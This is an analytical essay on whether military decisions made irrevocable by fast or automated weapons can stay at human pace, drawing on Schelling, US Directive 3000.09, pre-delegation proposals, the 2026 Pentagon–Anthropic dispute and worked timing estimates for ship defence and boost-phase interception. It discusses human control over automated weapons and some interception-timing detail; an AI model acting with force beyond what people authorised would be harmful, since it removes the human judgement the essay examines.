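# Automated defence and human decision time: can irrevocable military decisions be kept at human pace?

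## What makes a military decision irrevocable, and why its pace matters

Some weapons arrive faster than a person can respond to them. Armed forces therefore automate parts of their defence, such as the guns and missiles that protect a warship, so that these systems can detect and respond to an attack without waiting for a human order each time. Fast weapons also leave commanders and heads of government less time for graver decisions, such as whether to shoot down an aircraft that may be carrying passengers or to launch nuclear weapons on a warning that may be false. Strategists have argued since the late 1950s over how to give people enough time to make such decisions properly, and the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) through armed forces has reopened the argument.

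In their chapter on security and world order in *The Age of AI* (2021), former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher wrote, "Defenses will have to be automated without ceding the essential element of human control" (quoted in Gardels, *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*). They did not want AI systems that operate faster than human decision-makers to take irretrievable actions with strategic consequences. They argued that adversaries should agree on a mechanism to ensure that decisions that "may be irrevocable" proceed "at a pace conducive to human thought and deliberation", and that they should do so before a crisis leaves them no time to begin.

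The book had a mixed reception. In *The Age of AI*, a review for a US military journal, the political scientist John Sutherlin (2023) complained of a "nebulous" description of a decades-old issue. He meant the whole book, but the complaint fits this passage rather well, since the passage gives no mechanism, no list of irrevocable decisions and no length of time. *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, by the American economist Thomas Schelling (1960), had already examined the position of a leader who must decide within minutes on doubtful evidence, and it supplies much of what the 2021 proposal leaves out.

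### Decisions that nobody can take back

A military decision is irrevocable if nobody can undo its main effects once it is carried out. Shooting down an airliner and launching a nuclear weapon are both irrevocable. Turning a ship, calling a crew to stations or switching on a radar is usually revocable, although each may alarm an opponent. Compensation and apology do not make a decision revocable if its main effect was loss of life.

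The line between revocable and irrevocable decisions is harder to draw than these examples suggest, because a step that looks reversible can close off later options. Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) gives the example of the bombers of its day, which a commander could send toward their targets on warning and still recall. But recalled bombers came home short of fuel, with tired crews and perhaps in need of maintenance, and for some hours they were more vulnerable and less ready than if they had never left. A missile that needs fuelling just before launch poses the same problem if it cannot hold its fuel for long. It will soon become unready again, and Schelling wrote that it can "coerce a decision" in favour of war. Sorting decisions into revocable and irrevocable therefore requires considering what position a force would be in after turning back.

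Waiting can be irrevocable as well. A ship's crew can fire an interceptor at an incoming missile only while the missile is within reach and still far enough away. If they wait too long, they lose the chance to intercept it. Most of the difficulty of the subject comes from this. If only firing were irrevocable, the safe rule would be to hold fire whenever in doubt, and shooting would be the safe default if only waiting were. Because both are irrevocable, a defender who may be under attack has no neutral choice and must decide between them on the same ambiguous evidence.

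A nuclear force that can launch within fifteen minutes of a warning may deter an attacker well, but its leader faces what Schelling called "an awful choice" each time a warning comes in. The leader can launch and risk starting a war over a false alarm, or wait and risk losing the means of retaliation if the alarm was real.

### From detection to execution

Every response to an attack passes through the same stages. Someone or something detects an object, assesses what it is, decides what to do, transmits the order and executes it. The decision window is the time left for choosing after the other four stages have taken their share. As a sum:

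decision window = time until the last useful moment − (detection + assessment + transmission + execution)

Suppose a fast object comes over the horizon and will reach a warship in 60 seconds. The figures below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Stage | What happens | Crew alone | Crew with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Radar establishes a steady track | 8 s | 8 s |
| Assess | Missile, drone or civilian aircraft? | 20 s | 2 s |
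| Decide | An officer chooses to fire or to hold | 12 s left | 34 s left |
| Transmit | The order goes to the launcher | 5 s | 1 s |
| Execute | The interceptor launches and reaches the object | 15 s | 15 s |

Automating assessment and transmission almost triples the officer's window, from 12 seconds to 34. Here automation supports human control, and a navy that refused the software on principle would leave its officers less time to think. If the navy automates the decision as well, the launcher fires at about the eleventh second. Firing that early may improve the chance of a hit, or allow a second shot if the first one misses, which is a real military gain, but it removes the 34 seconds in which the officer could have chosen whether to fire.

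Automation can also reduce human choice in less obvious ways. An officer who sees the words "hostile missile" on a screen instead of a raw radar track has more time to decide but less reason to question what the screen shows. Automating the relay of orders removes a person who might have queried a strange one. An incident during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 illustrates what such people can contribute. Scott Sagan told the story in his book *Limits of Safety*, and the *Introduction* to a 2026 roundtable on emerging technologies in the *Texas National Security Review* retells it. A bear at the perimeter of a base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off alarms at military bases across the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, the one for the start of a war. An officer recognised the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off. He had time to do so because of a delay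 between the alarm and the take-off, which an engineer looking only to cut delays might well have removed.

### In, on and out of the loop

Governments and armed forces usually describe human control by where a person sits relative to a "loop", the cycle from detection to action. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the specific action. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* gives the US Defense Department's 2012 wording, which covers weapons that require "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene.

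These definitions don't specify how much time the human must have. If the ship's launcher waits for an officer's approval, the officer is in the loop whether there are 34 seconds to decide or two. If the launcher instead fires unless the officer stops it, the time to object depends on its design. The officer has about a second if the launcher fires as soon as the software has labelled the track, and the full 34 if it holds until the last useful moment. The officer is on the loop under both designs, but has a practical chance of preventing a mistake only under the second.

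The human's position in the loop determines what happens when time runs out. If the officer is still thinking, a system that needs approval does not launch an interceptor, while a system that fires unless vetoed does. Either outcome may be irrevocable, so a designer who chooses the loop position also chooses which irrevocable error will follow if the human is too slow. Making that choice in advance may be sensible, but it does not give the human enough time to decide.

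Humans deliberate even about a weapon that fires with nobody in the loop. They decide to install it, choose the conditions under which it fires and switch it on, perhaps after months of argument. This is a form of pre-delegation, in which leaders authorise subordinates or machines in advance to act when stated conditions are met. The deliberation may have been thorough, but it came before the event, so those involved could not examine the particular object that later appeared on the radar.

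Human pace, the standard that Kissinger and his co-authors were aiming for, therefore means a speed at which a person can understand the situation, question the evidence and refuse. An officer who approves forty targets in a row at two seconds each is nominally "in the loop" but fails this standard. The distinction also matters for diplomacy, because the nuclear powers' public promises of human control refer to a human in the loop or to human involvement, terms for which the Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions.

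### The premium on haste

Missile flight time limits how long leaders have to decide, but Schelling showed that much of the pressure on them comes from what each side expects to lose by acting second.

Schelling began from the popular fear of accidental war, in which a seagull or a meteor on a radar screen brings on a catastrophe. "Accidents do not cause war," he answered. "Decisions cause war." Accidents can trigger decisions, so they are worth preventing, but Schelling also asked why a leader with a doubtful radar picture would decide to attack. His answer was that the leader weighs starting a war now against the chance of a worse war started by the other side if he hesitates, rather than against peace.

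Schelling made the comparison in words, but it can also be written as a calculation. Let peace count as zero loss, F be the loss in a war that a leader's own side starts, S the greater loss in a war that the enemy starts, and p the chance that the enemy will attack if the leader waits. Attacking looks like the lesser evil when F is smaller than p × S, or equivalently when p is greater than F ÷ S. If F is 90 and S is 100, the leader would have to be more than 90 percent sure that an attack was coming. If new weapons make a surprise attack so effective that F falls to 30, anything above 30 percent is enough, even though neither side has become more hostile. No real leader could estimate these numbers with any confidence, but whatever they are, a greater advantage from striking first makes an attack seem prudent on weaker evidence.

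The other side's leaders are making the same calculation, and each side's estimate of p depends on how nervous it thinks the other is. Schelling's example was a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But each may fear that the other is about to shoot, and may fear that the other fears the same, so the meeting can end in shooting even though neither wanted it to. Even a small initial suspicion can grow as each side takes the other's fear into account.

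In the chapter on mutual alarm in *Arms and Influence*, Schelling called this advantage in speed the "premium on haste" and "the greatest piece of mischief that can be introduced into military forces". He argued that weapons that reward the quicker side in a crisis also reward going to war. His historical example was 1914, when railways could carry an army to the frontier in days, so each continental power had to fear that its neighbour would get there first. Mobilisation timetables were so intricate that a pause would have thrown them into confusion. Countries prepared for war by the same steps they would take to launch one, so an enemy could not tell precaution from attack. Russia could mobilise fully, which would alarm Germany, or mobilise only against Austria, which would leave it exposed because it could not convert a partial mobilisation into a full one.

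Schelling then asked his readers to imagine the same powers as islands, with a hundred miles of rough water between each and its worst enemy. An invader's troopships would have been easy targets, so the defender would have had the advantage, and a government that wanted to wait could have done so. On this view, haste comes from geography and equipment, and governments choose their equipment. If each side has forces that can survive without striking first, and each knows that the other does too, then in Schelling's words both "can afford the rule: When in doubt, wait". Each side's waiting also makes it safer for the other to wait.

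Schelling saw objections to his own case. An enemy may be more tempted to attack if it learns that a government distrusts its warning system and will wait until bombs have landed before responding. He also allowed that some instability can make governments careful, as passengers sit stiller in a canoe than in a rowboat. States also do not always want the calm he described. The historian Francis Gavin, whose work the *Introduction* summarises, points out that the United States never fully accepted that an adversary's nuclear weapons should deter it, and planned during the Cold War for nuclear wars that it might win. A government that hopes to win such a war will want to be able to act quickly, whatever it thinks of other states doing the same.

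Researchers cite AI on both sides of this argument. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, lists the speed of AI-enabled warfare and the bypassing of human "firebreaks" against escalation among the risks that researchers have identified, but adds that this assessment may change as people gain experience with the systems. The *Introduction* warns of shorter timelines but also notes that surveillance from space can give governments more time to understand a crisis. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, present the most pessimistic version. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find an opponent's submarines and mobile missiles, while others, such as the political scientist James Fearon, expect countermeasures to prevent this. Rendall and colleagues observe that the fear could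 make states quick to strike even if Fearon is right. This is Schelling's mechanism, because p is a belief and can set off the spiral even when it is false.

### Putting the question so that evidence can answer it

"Keep humans in control" is too vague to test, so it is of little use to an officer who must design an arrangement or an inspector who must judge one. The stages and definitions above allow a stricter standard. For any particular decision, engineers can estimate the decision window, and experimenters can measure how long trained people take to understand a situation of that kind, question the evidence and refuse. If the window is shorter than the time people need, nobody is deciding at human pace, whatever the doctrine prescribes. If it is long enough, the next step is to identify the risks of waiting, perhaps a lower chance of interception or a force that might not survive the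 delay. An opponent's fears also affect how much time is available, so whether a country can keep a decision at human pace will depend partly on what its rivals build and believe.

The question, then, is which decisions people can keep at human pace, what they would have to give up to do so, and under what conditions. The answer may differ between a ship's captain with a missile on the horizon and a president with a warning of nuclear attack.

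## Deciding which defensive actions a machine may take

A captain with a missile on the horizon has the stronger case for automation. In the warship example, the officer had 34 seconds to decide about a single missile. If the attacker uses a faster missile or fires from closer in, the officer loses those seconds, and training cannot restore them. The navy must then let the ship's defences fire automatically or accept that such missiles will hit.

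Large numbers of incoming weapons can overwhelm human decision-makers, just as speed can. An attack that overwhelms a defence by numbers is called a saturation attack. Suppose that 20 rockets reach the edge of a base's defences within one minute, and that an officer needs ten seconds to judge each of them (the figures are again invented). One officer can judge only six in that time, so the other 14 go unanswered. If N objects arrive over T seconds and each judgement takes t seconds, the base needs N × t ÷ T officers, rounded up, which is four here. But the attacker can respond to extra officers by firing more rockets, which are easier to get than trained officers.

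An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a US national security publication, applies the argument to computer networks. It relies on the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of how long attackers take, on average, to exploit a software flaw after it is disclosed. The average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker's projections that it will fall to an hour by the end of 2026 and a minute by 2028 are extrapolations, and an average across all flaws does not show how long any particular network has. Even so, a defender who takes a month to install a repair, which was usually fast enough five years ago, is now usually too late.

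The author also argues that a reviewer who cannot verify the software's work will approve it anyway, so the review adds delay without adding safety. The example is Microsoft's "digital escorts". Microsoft paid these Americans to enter code changes into US government systems for engineers in China, whom Pentagon rules barred from the systems. Many escorts did not understand the changes they were making. Anyone who wants to keep a person in the loop therefore has to show that the person would catch errors.

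Automated interception may also help people to take more time over graver decisions. If a base's defences stop the first rockets without waiting for orders, its commander risks less by taking an hour to decide whether to strike back. Schelling's rule of waiting when in doubt depends on waiting being safe enough, and a good defence makes it safer. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes testimony to a Senate committee in 2020 in which General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the US-Canadian air defence command NORAD, proposed a division of this kind. He wanted to move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop, so that machines could act at "the speed of relevance" while people kept the decisions that they ought, morally, to make themselves, but he did not list those decisions.

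### Four questions and six actions

Four questions help to decide which defensive actions a machine may take: whether anyone can undo the effect, who would die if the machine were wrong, whether the adversary could read the act as an attack, and whether waiting would destroy the option. The risk of losing the option is the reason to automate, and the other three questions help to judge how much harm a mistake would do.

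| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Who dies if the machine is wrong? | Could the adversary read it as an attack? | Does waiting destroy the option? | A sensible role for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepting a rocket | No | Usually nobody, though debris may hit people | Hardly, over the defender's own territory | Yes, within seconds | Fires by itself under supervision |
| Shooting down an unidentified aircraft | No | Everyone aboard | Yes, if the aircraft is the adversary's | Sometimes, within minutes | Tracks and advises; a person fires |
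| Isolating a network | Mostly, by reconnecting it | Usually nobody, unless a hospital or power grid depends on it | Rarely | Often, as the intruder spreads | Acts by itself, except on networks listed beforehand |
| Hacking back | Only in part | Perhaps people who rely on an innocent party's computers | Yes | Rarely, if the defender can block or disconnect | Gathers evidence; a person decides |
| Striking a launch site | No | The crew and anyone nearby | Yes | Sometimes, if the launcher can move | Locates and advises; a person decides |
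| Nuclear retaliation | No | Possibly millions | Yes | Only if the force might not survive | Has no authority to launch; a leader decides |

Reversibility alone would make a poor rule for deciding which defensive actions to automate. Nobody can call back an interceptor, so a ban on every irrevocable automated act would also ban rocket defence, where a mistake usually wastes one interceptor. Reversible acts can also do harm. If a machine isolates a hospital's network in the morning, an administrator can reconnect it in the afternoon, but that does not help a patient who needed it in the meantime. The safety of automatic isolation therefore depends on a list of exempt systems, which somebody has to write and keep up to date.

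An unidentified aircraft is the hardest case, because waiting may remove the chance to stop an attack, and shooting the aircraft down by mistake kills everyone on board. US Patriot missile batteries mistakenly shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The four questions help show what a government could buy to face that choice less often, such as better identification, longer-range radar, or a last line of defence close to possible targets. They do not settle what an officer should do when there is no time left to wait.

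Striking a launch site can seem as urgent as intercepting a rocket, since a mobile launcher may drive away. But a defender who lets the launcher go still has interceptors and shelters, and may find it again later. Once a rocket is in flight, there is no later chance to stop it. Assessing whether a decision can wait therefore has to include what options would remain if the chance passed. Otherwise, every fleeting target becomes a reason to automate. Whether nuclear retaliation can wait depends on whether the nuclear force can survive an attack. US policy has so far left the decision to retaliate to a person. A 2024 White House framework, which DiNapoli also quotes, prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

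Hacking back means breaking into an attacker's computers to stop or punish an intrusion. Software can do this as fast as it can isolate a network, but isolation changes only the defender's own equipment. Attackers commonly route their traffic through computers they have taken over, so the machine that seems to be attacking may belong to a clinic or a company in a third country. An attacker who learns that a defence hacks back automatically can also choose whom it hits, by staging an intrusion that appears to come from their computers.

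Automatic hacking back is easiest to justify when the defender can stop an attack only at its source. Such attacks may exist, but a defender can usually filter the traffic or disconnect while people work out who is responsible. The falling times on the Zero Day Clock support automatic repair and isolation, but give little support to hacking back. The Cipher Brief article favours machine-speed defence, and also calls for rules that separate reversible actions from irreversible ones and contained effects from uncontained ones.

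### What the US directive allows

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has had a written policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since November 2012. The department last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive sets conditions, though it is often mistaken for a ban. Breaking Defense (2023) reported at the time of the revision that it does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon.

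The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. If operators can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, the weapon is "operator-supervised", which roughly means a human is on the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

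Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development begins and again before the forces receive them. Operator-supervised weapons used for local defence are exempt from this review if they target only materiel and intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" on staffed installations or crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft. A similar exemption covers the defence of deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. Exempt weapons must still pass realistic tests, and designers must still allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If a weapon cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get further input from the operator.

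This matches the first row of the table fairly closely. The exemption applies when waiting would mean losing the chance to act, the target is an object rather than a person, and the defender is protecting its own people. It covers only interception, so an autonomous weapon for striking the launch site would have to go through senior review.

The wording leaves a good deal open, however:

- The directive gives no length of time for "time-critical", and a programme office need not show that people would be too slow. Nor does it give a minimum time for the supervisor to object.
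- A piloted aircraft is materiel with a person inside. The exemption has no separate rule for that case, although it is the one in which a mistake is most likely to kill.
- Cyberspace capabilities fall outside the directive altogether, so it places no limit on automatic hacking back.
- In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review.

The idea of a specific target group offers a way around the saturation problem, but such a group is hard to define. An officer facing 20 rockets could select the whole salvo in one decision rather than 20. That might take ten seconds instead of 200, and a person would still have chosen the target. The directive rules out general classes, such as every tank of one model, but doesn't limit how far a group may scatter and still count as one group. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't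 Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm against a particular tank formation. The swarm takes 20 minutes to arrive, and the formation breaks up in that time. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is unclear whether a person selected those targets. Group approval suits incoming rockets better, because they cannot take cover or change hands in the half-minute before they land.

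The same analysis describes a weapon whose category depends on a setting. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself, with an operator on the loop. In 2023 Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision on each target. The hardware would allow less human control than that. An armed force that keeps people in control by policy alone can drop that control quickly in wartime, without buying anything new. The directive partly addresses this by treating a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous for review.

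On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. It also recommends that the Pentagon treat the software linking sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right. In July the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported on a parallel effort in the Senate.

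The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter that anticipates AI starting actions while people monitor them, and adds that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both may be accurate, since the doctrine concerns the future and the official was describing current practice. But the assurance depends largely on which decisions count as "critical", a term the official did not define.

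In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using counter-drone systems. The memo speeds up approval and delivery of the equipment but leaves the rules for using it unchanged, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Commanders should consider delay, as the rocket example shows, but faster approval also leaves less time for the tests needed to justify trusting these machines, and the offices that check them are short of staff. In October the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).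 The division that helps teach the department's guidelines for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

### When a machine could start a war

Rules for ships and bases concern how forces fight. A state could also automate its own self-defence, so that software detects an attack on the country and responds with force. In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) say they think scholars have neglected this possibility in favour of battlefield weapons. They distinguish it from decision support, in which AI advises leaders who still decide. With automated self-defence, a government could in effect delegate the start of a war to a machine. Erskine and Miller's examples are uncrewed vessels or aircraft that react to one another, and automatic responses to cyber attacks.

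Hacking back could lead a state to use force against another country without choosing to. A government might install software to protect its networks and later permit it to disable an attacker's computers. If the software then disables a power station abroad, the other country may well conclude that the attack was deliberate, even though nobody in the government decided at the time to use force.

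The law professor Ashley Deeks has worked out some of the legal consequences, and her recommendations appear in Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a submission to the United Nations from an Australian-funded project that Erskine led. Deeks notes that a system could go wrong if its makers train it badly, another state corrupts its data, or it interacts with a rival's system in a way that neither side intended. If the error leads a state to use force, Deeks thinks the state has probably broken international law unless it made an honest and objectively reasonable mistake or some recognised excuse applies.

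That test is awkward to apply to automation. When a pilot fires on the wrong aircraft, investigators can ask what the pilot believed and whether the belief was reasonable. If software responds to an attack while everyone is asleep, nobody has formed a belief about that attack. Investigators would have to ask instead whether officials were reasonable to trust the software with such a decision. Deeks describes the law on this question as "nascent", so she urges leaders to say clearly whether domestic law lets them delegate the use of force to autonomous systems, and by what standards.

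She also warns that adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's, so states should hesitate to deploy systems that are no more accurate than people. Some governments, however, might find a malfunction easier to accept than a deliberate act. It is also hard to show that software recognises surprise attacks more accurately than people do, because engineers cannot test it on hundreds of real ones, as they can test an interceptor battery by firing hundreds of rockets at it and counting the failures.

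### Deliberating beforehand

Another way to handle the problem of speed is pre-delegation, in which people decide before a crisis the conditions under which a machine may respond. A response that takes half a second can then still rest on months of human judgement.

In the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower secretly gave senior US commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or means to reach him. The authority extended to nuclear air-defence weapons, because Soviet bombers might have passed before commanders could reach the president. The arrangement made it pointless to attack Washington in the hope of paralysing the American response. But it also meant, as national security adviser McGeorge Bundy warned the new president, John F. Kennedy, in January 1961, that a commander facing a substantial Soviet attack might start a nuclear war on his own initiative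 if he could not reach Kennedy.

Eisenhower delegated to people, however. A general with written authority still had to judge whether the attack was real and whether the president was out of reach. He could doubt the reports, try another telephone line or decline to fire. Software acts once its written conditions are met, unless its designers have programmed further checks or a way to hold fire. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system was more automated, though people remained part of it.

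*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that commanders use an "advance control directive" to delegate responsibly to autonomous systems. The idea is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. A commander would first study the system's behaviour in simulation, where engineers would slow a fast system down until she could follow each choice. Experts would brief her on the likely outcomes. The directive would then set out the missions and operating limits she authorises, the conditions for which engineers have tested the system, her goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for each function. It would also require records for later investigation, and planning would cover what the system must not do. Her superiors would have to understand the directive and accept ultimate responsibility for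 the deployment.

For Devitt, the directive's validity depends partly on the quality of the deliberation behind it. A patient who signs after one hurried conversation has given weaker consent than one who has discussed the decision with doctors many times. In the same way, a commander who received only part of the relevant information has not really authorised what follows. This standard is stricter than requiring a signature on a procurement form. It remains a proposal, and Devitt notes that Australia, her case study, has not adopted it.

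The main objection also comes from her medical comparison. Advance care directives have been in use since the 1970s, and much of the evidence that Devitt cites shows no link between them and the outcomes that matter. Illness near the end of life changes quickly, and patients struggle to imagine situations they haven't experienced. War is no easier to imagine, and an enemy will look for cases that the planners missed. Devitt concedes that planners "ought to take seriously" this record. She replies that engineers can restrict a machine to a few functions that people can plan for, and that the machine cannot reconsider the agreement. But this could be fatal if the situation differs from the one in the document, whereas a patient's relatives can tell the doctors that she never meant her directive to apply.

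The strength of the objection depends on what triggers the action. "An object on this path will land in the town within 40 seconds" is a statement about physics that means much the same in peacetime as in war, and planners can test it beforehand. "The enemy has begun a war" is an interpretation, and its truth may depend on a speech that morning, an exercise somebody forgot to announce or a faulty sensor. People can sensibly pre-delegate a response to the first kind of statement, but if they do so for a claim about intentions, they are guessing at a context that does not exist yet.

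Pre-delegation also makes it harder to say what a promise to keep a human in or on the loop means. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, uses the comparison of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. The driver is in the loop if it includes setting the speed and steering, but on the loop if it includes only the adjustment of speed and distance. A government could likewise call a weapon human-controlled because a commander approved its conditions months earlier. DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to drop loop terminology and require meaningful human control, which people can exercise at several stages of a system's life. His proposal rightly counts work done beforehand, but it would go too far if it let that work replace judgement at the time of action in cases where the decision depends entirely on context.

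### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic supplied its AI model Claude to the US military, but in early 2026 the company and the Pentagon disagreed over the contract terms for its use. Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted terms that permitted every lawful use. Just Security cites the dispute as a sign that definitions once left to specialists had become a subject of public debate.

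In February the *Washington Post* reported that a senior Pentagon official had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile if one were launched at the United States. According to an unnamed defence official, Amodei answered in effect that the Pentagon could call the company and they would work it out. An Anthropic spokesperson said that this account was false and that the company had already agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. Because the account is disputed, it is weak evidence of what the company would have done.

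Pentagon officials said that they had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, that law and policy already governed such matters, and that a supplier should not dictate military operations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to run them. Talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic broke down at the end of February. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company went to court.

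The missile hypothetical is persuasive because it describes interception, where the case for automation is strongest. It has little bearing on weapons that select people on a battlefield, where a mistake kills someone and waiting often leaves other options. It also raises the question of whether a supplier's consent should be required between detection and firing. If the military had to telephone a company during an attack, the call would use up some of the time available to decide, and the Pentagon's complaint about that delay would be fair whoever answered. A restriction agreed in the contract beforehand takes no time during the attack, but it may forbid something the military turns out to need.

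According to the Small Wars Journal (2026), NSPM-11 requires contracts to prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval, and directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" contrary to the policy. Commanders remain personally accountable. The Pentagon already had other suppliers, having announced agreements in May with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). These measures settle who may switch a system off, but answering Amodei's objection about reliability requires test results for a particular model in a particular task.

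## How much time an attack leaves

The decision window is the weapon's flight time minus the time taken by detection, assessment, transmission and execution. Accounts of fast weapons often give only the flight time, but the time these steps take matters just as much, and governments control several of them by choosing where to put radars, submarines and missiles. The four cases below range from a missile that threatens one ship to an attack that threatens a country.

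### A missile over the horizon

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the water, so the curve of the earth hides it from a ship's radar until late in its flight. The distance at which the radar can first detect it depends on the height of both:

radar horizon in km ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height), with heights in metres

RF Essentials, a reference site for radar engineers, explains the geometry behind this rule. The distance from an antenna to its horizon is √(2 × earth's radius × 4/3 × antenna height), where the 4/3 allows for the slight downward bending of radar beams in the lower atmosphere. With an earth radius of 6,371 km and the antenna height in metres, the distance in kilometres is 4.12 × √height. The missile's height adds a second distance, calculated the same way.

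An antenna 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying 5 metres above the water from about 27.6 km away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in 92 seconds. At 850 metres per second, it takes 32 seconds. These figures are averages, because humid air just above the sea can carry a radar beam past the horizon or weaken it before it gets there.

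In the warship example, the crew alone spent 48 seconds on everything except the decision, and 26 seconds with software. Applying those invented handling times to the two missiles gives this:

| Missile speed | Horizon to ship | Left to decide, crew alone | Left to decide, with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 92 s | 44 s | 66 s |
| 850 m/s | 32 s | None (16 s too late) | 6 s |

Software gives the officer some extra time against the slower missile. The faster one hits before a crew without software can fire. With software, the crew has six seconds, enough to press a button but hardly enough to question what the screen shows. A second missile would use up those six seconds.

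Navies have responded by automating their defences. Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun with its own radar that the US Navy has carried since around 1980, can search for, assess and track targets, fire at them and check whether it has hit, without an order for each shot. Its useful range is only a mile or so. The slower missile crosses that distance in about five seconds and the faster one in two, so the crew has to switch Phalanx to automatic beforehand for it to work.

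Aegis, the combat system of the navy's cruisers and destroyers, links the ship's main radar to longer-range interceptors and gives the captain more choice. The captain can keep every engagement manual, have the system prepare engagements for an officer to approve, or put it in an automatic mode in which it fires at any track that meets conditions the captain has approved. These conditions, which the navy calls doctrine statements, can cover speed, height, direction and the area a track comes from. In the automatic mode the crew are on the loop, meaning they can still inhibit firing, but they may have only seconds to do so.

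Raising a radar antenna extends its horizon, but doubling the mast to 40 metres adds less than 8 km. Radar on an aircraft at 9,000 metres has a horizon of about 400 km against the same missile. If it can detect such a small object against the waves and pass the track to the ship, the warning grows to 22 minutes for the slower missile and nearly eight for the faster. A captain can also stay further from a hostile coast, which gives the launcher less chance of finding the ship. So a 32-second warning may be the result of sailing near the coast without an aircraft overhead.

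### Hitting a rocket while its engine burns

Missile defence allows the least time in boost-phase interception, which means hitting a long-range missile while its engines are still burning. Its advantage is that one hit destroys the missile before it can release warheads or decoys. But the defender has only a few minutes, and must use part of them to work out where the missile is going.

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) gives the timing for intercepting two North Korean missiles from orbit, the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 and the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18. Times are measured from launch.

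| | Hwasong-15 | Hwasong-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the launch | 45 s | 30 s |
| Computers have a trajectory good enough to fire on | 65 s | 45 s |
| Latest useful interception | 285 s | 165 s |
| Engines burn out | 289 s | about 170 s |
| Left for the interceptor's flight | 220 s | 120 s |
| Interceptors needed against ten missiles, with no time to decide | about 4,000 | about 16,000 |
| Interceptors needed if someone has 30 s to decide | about 5,500 | about 36,000 |

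The interception times assume that Alaska and northern cities elsewhere in the country are left undefended. Protecting those cities would shorten the times by another 10 seconds, and protecting Alaska would shorten them by 20 or more. The burn times fit an older National Academies estimate, which put the time from detection to the end of the boost at no more than 250 seconds, even for slow-burning missiles.

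The study defines "decision time" as any time after the first trajectory estimate in which people or software could check whether the object is a long-range missile, some other rocket or a trick. The basic design allows no decision time, so the interceptors launch almost automatically.

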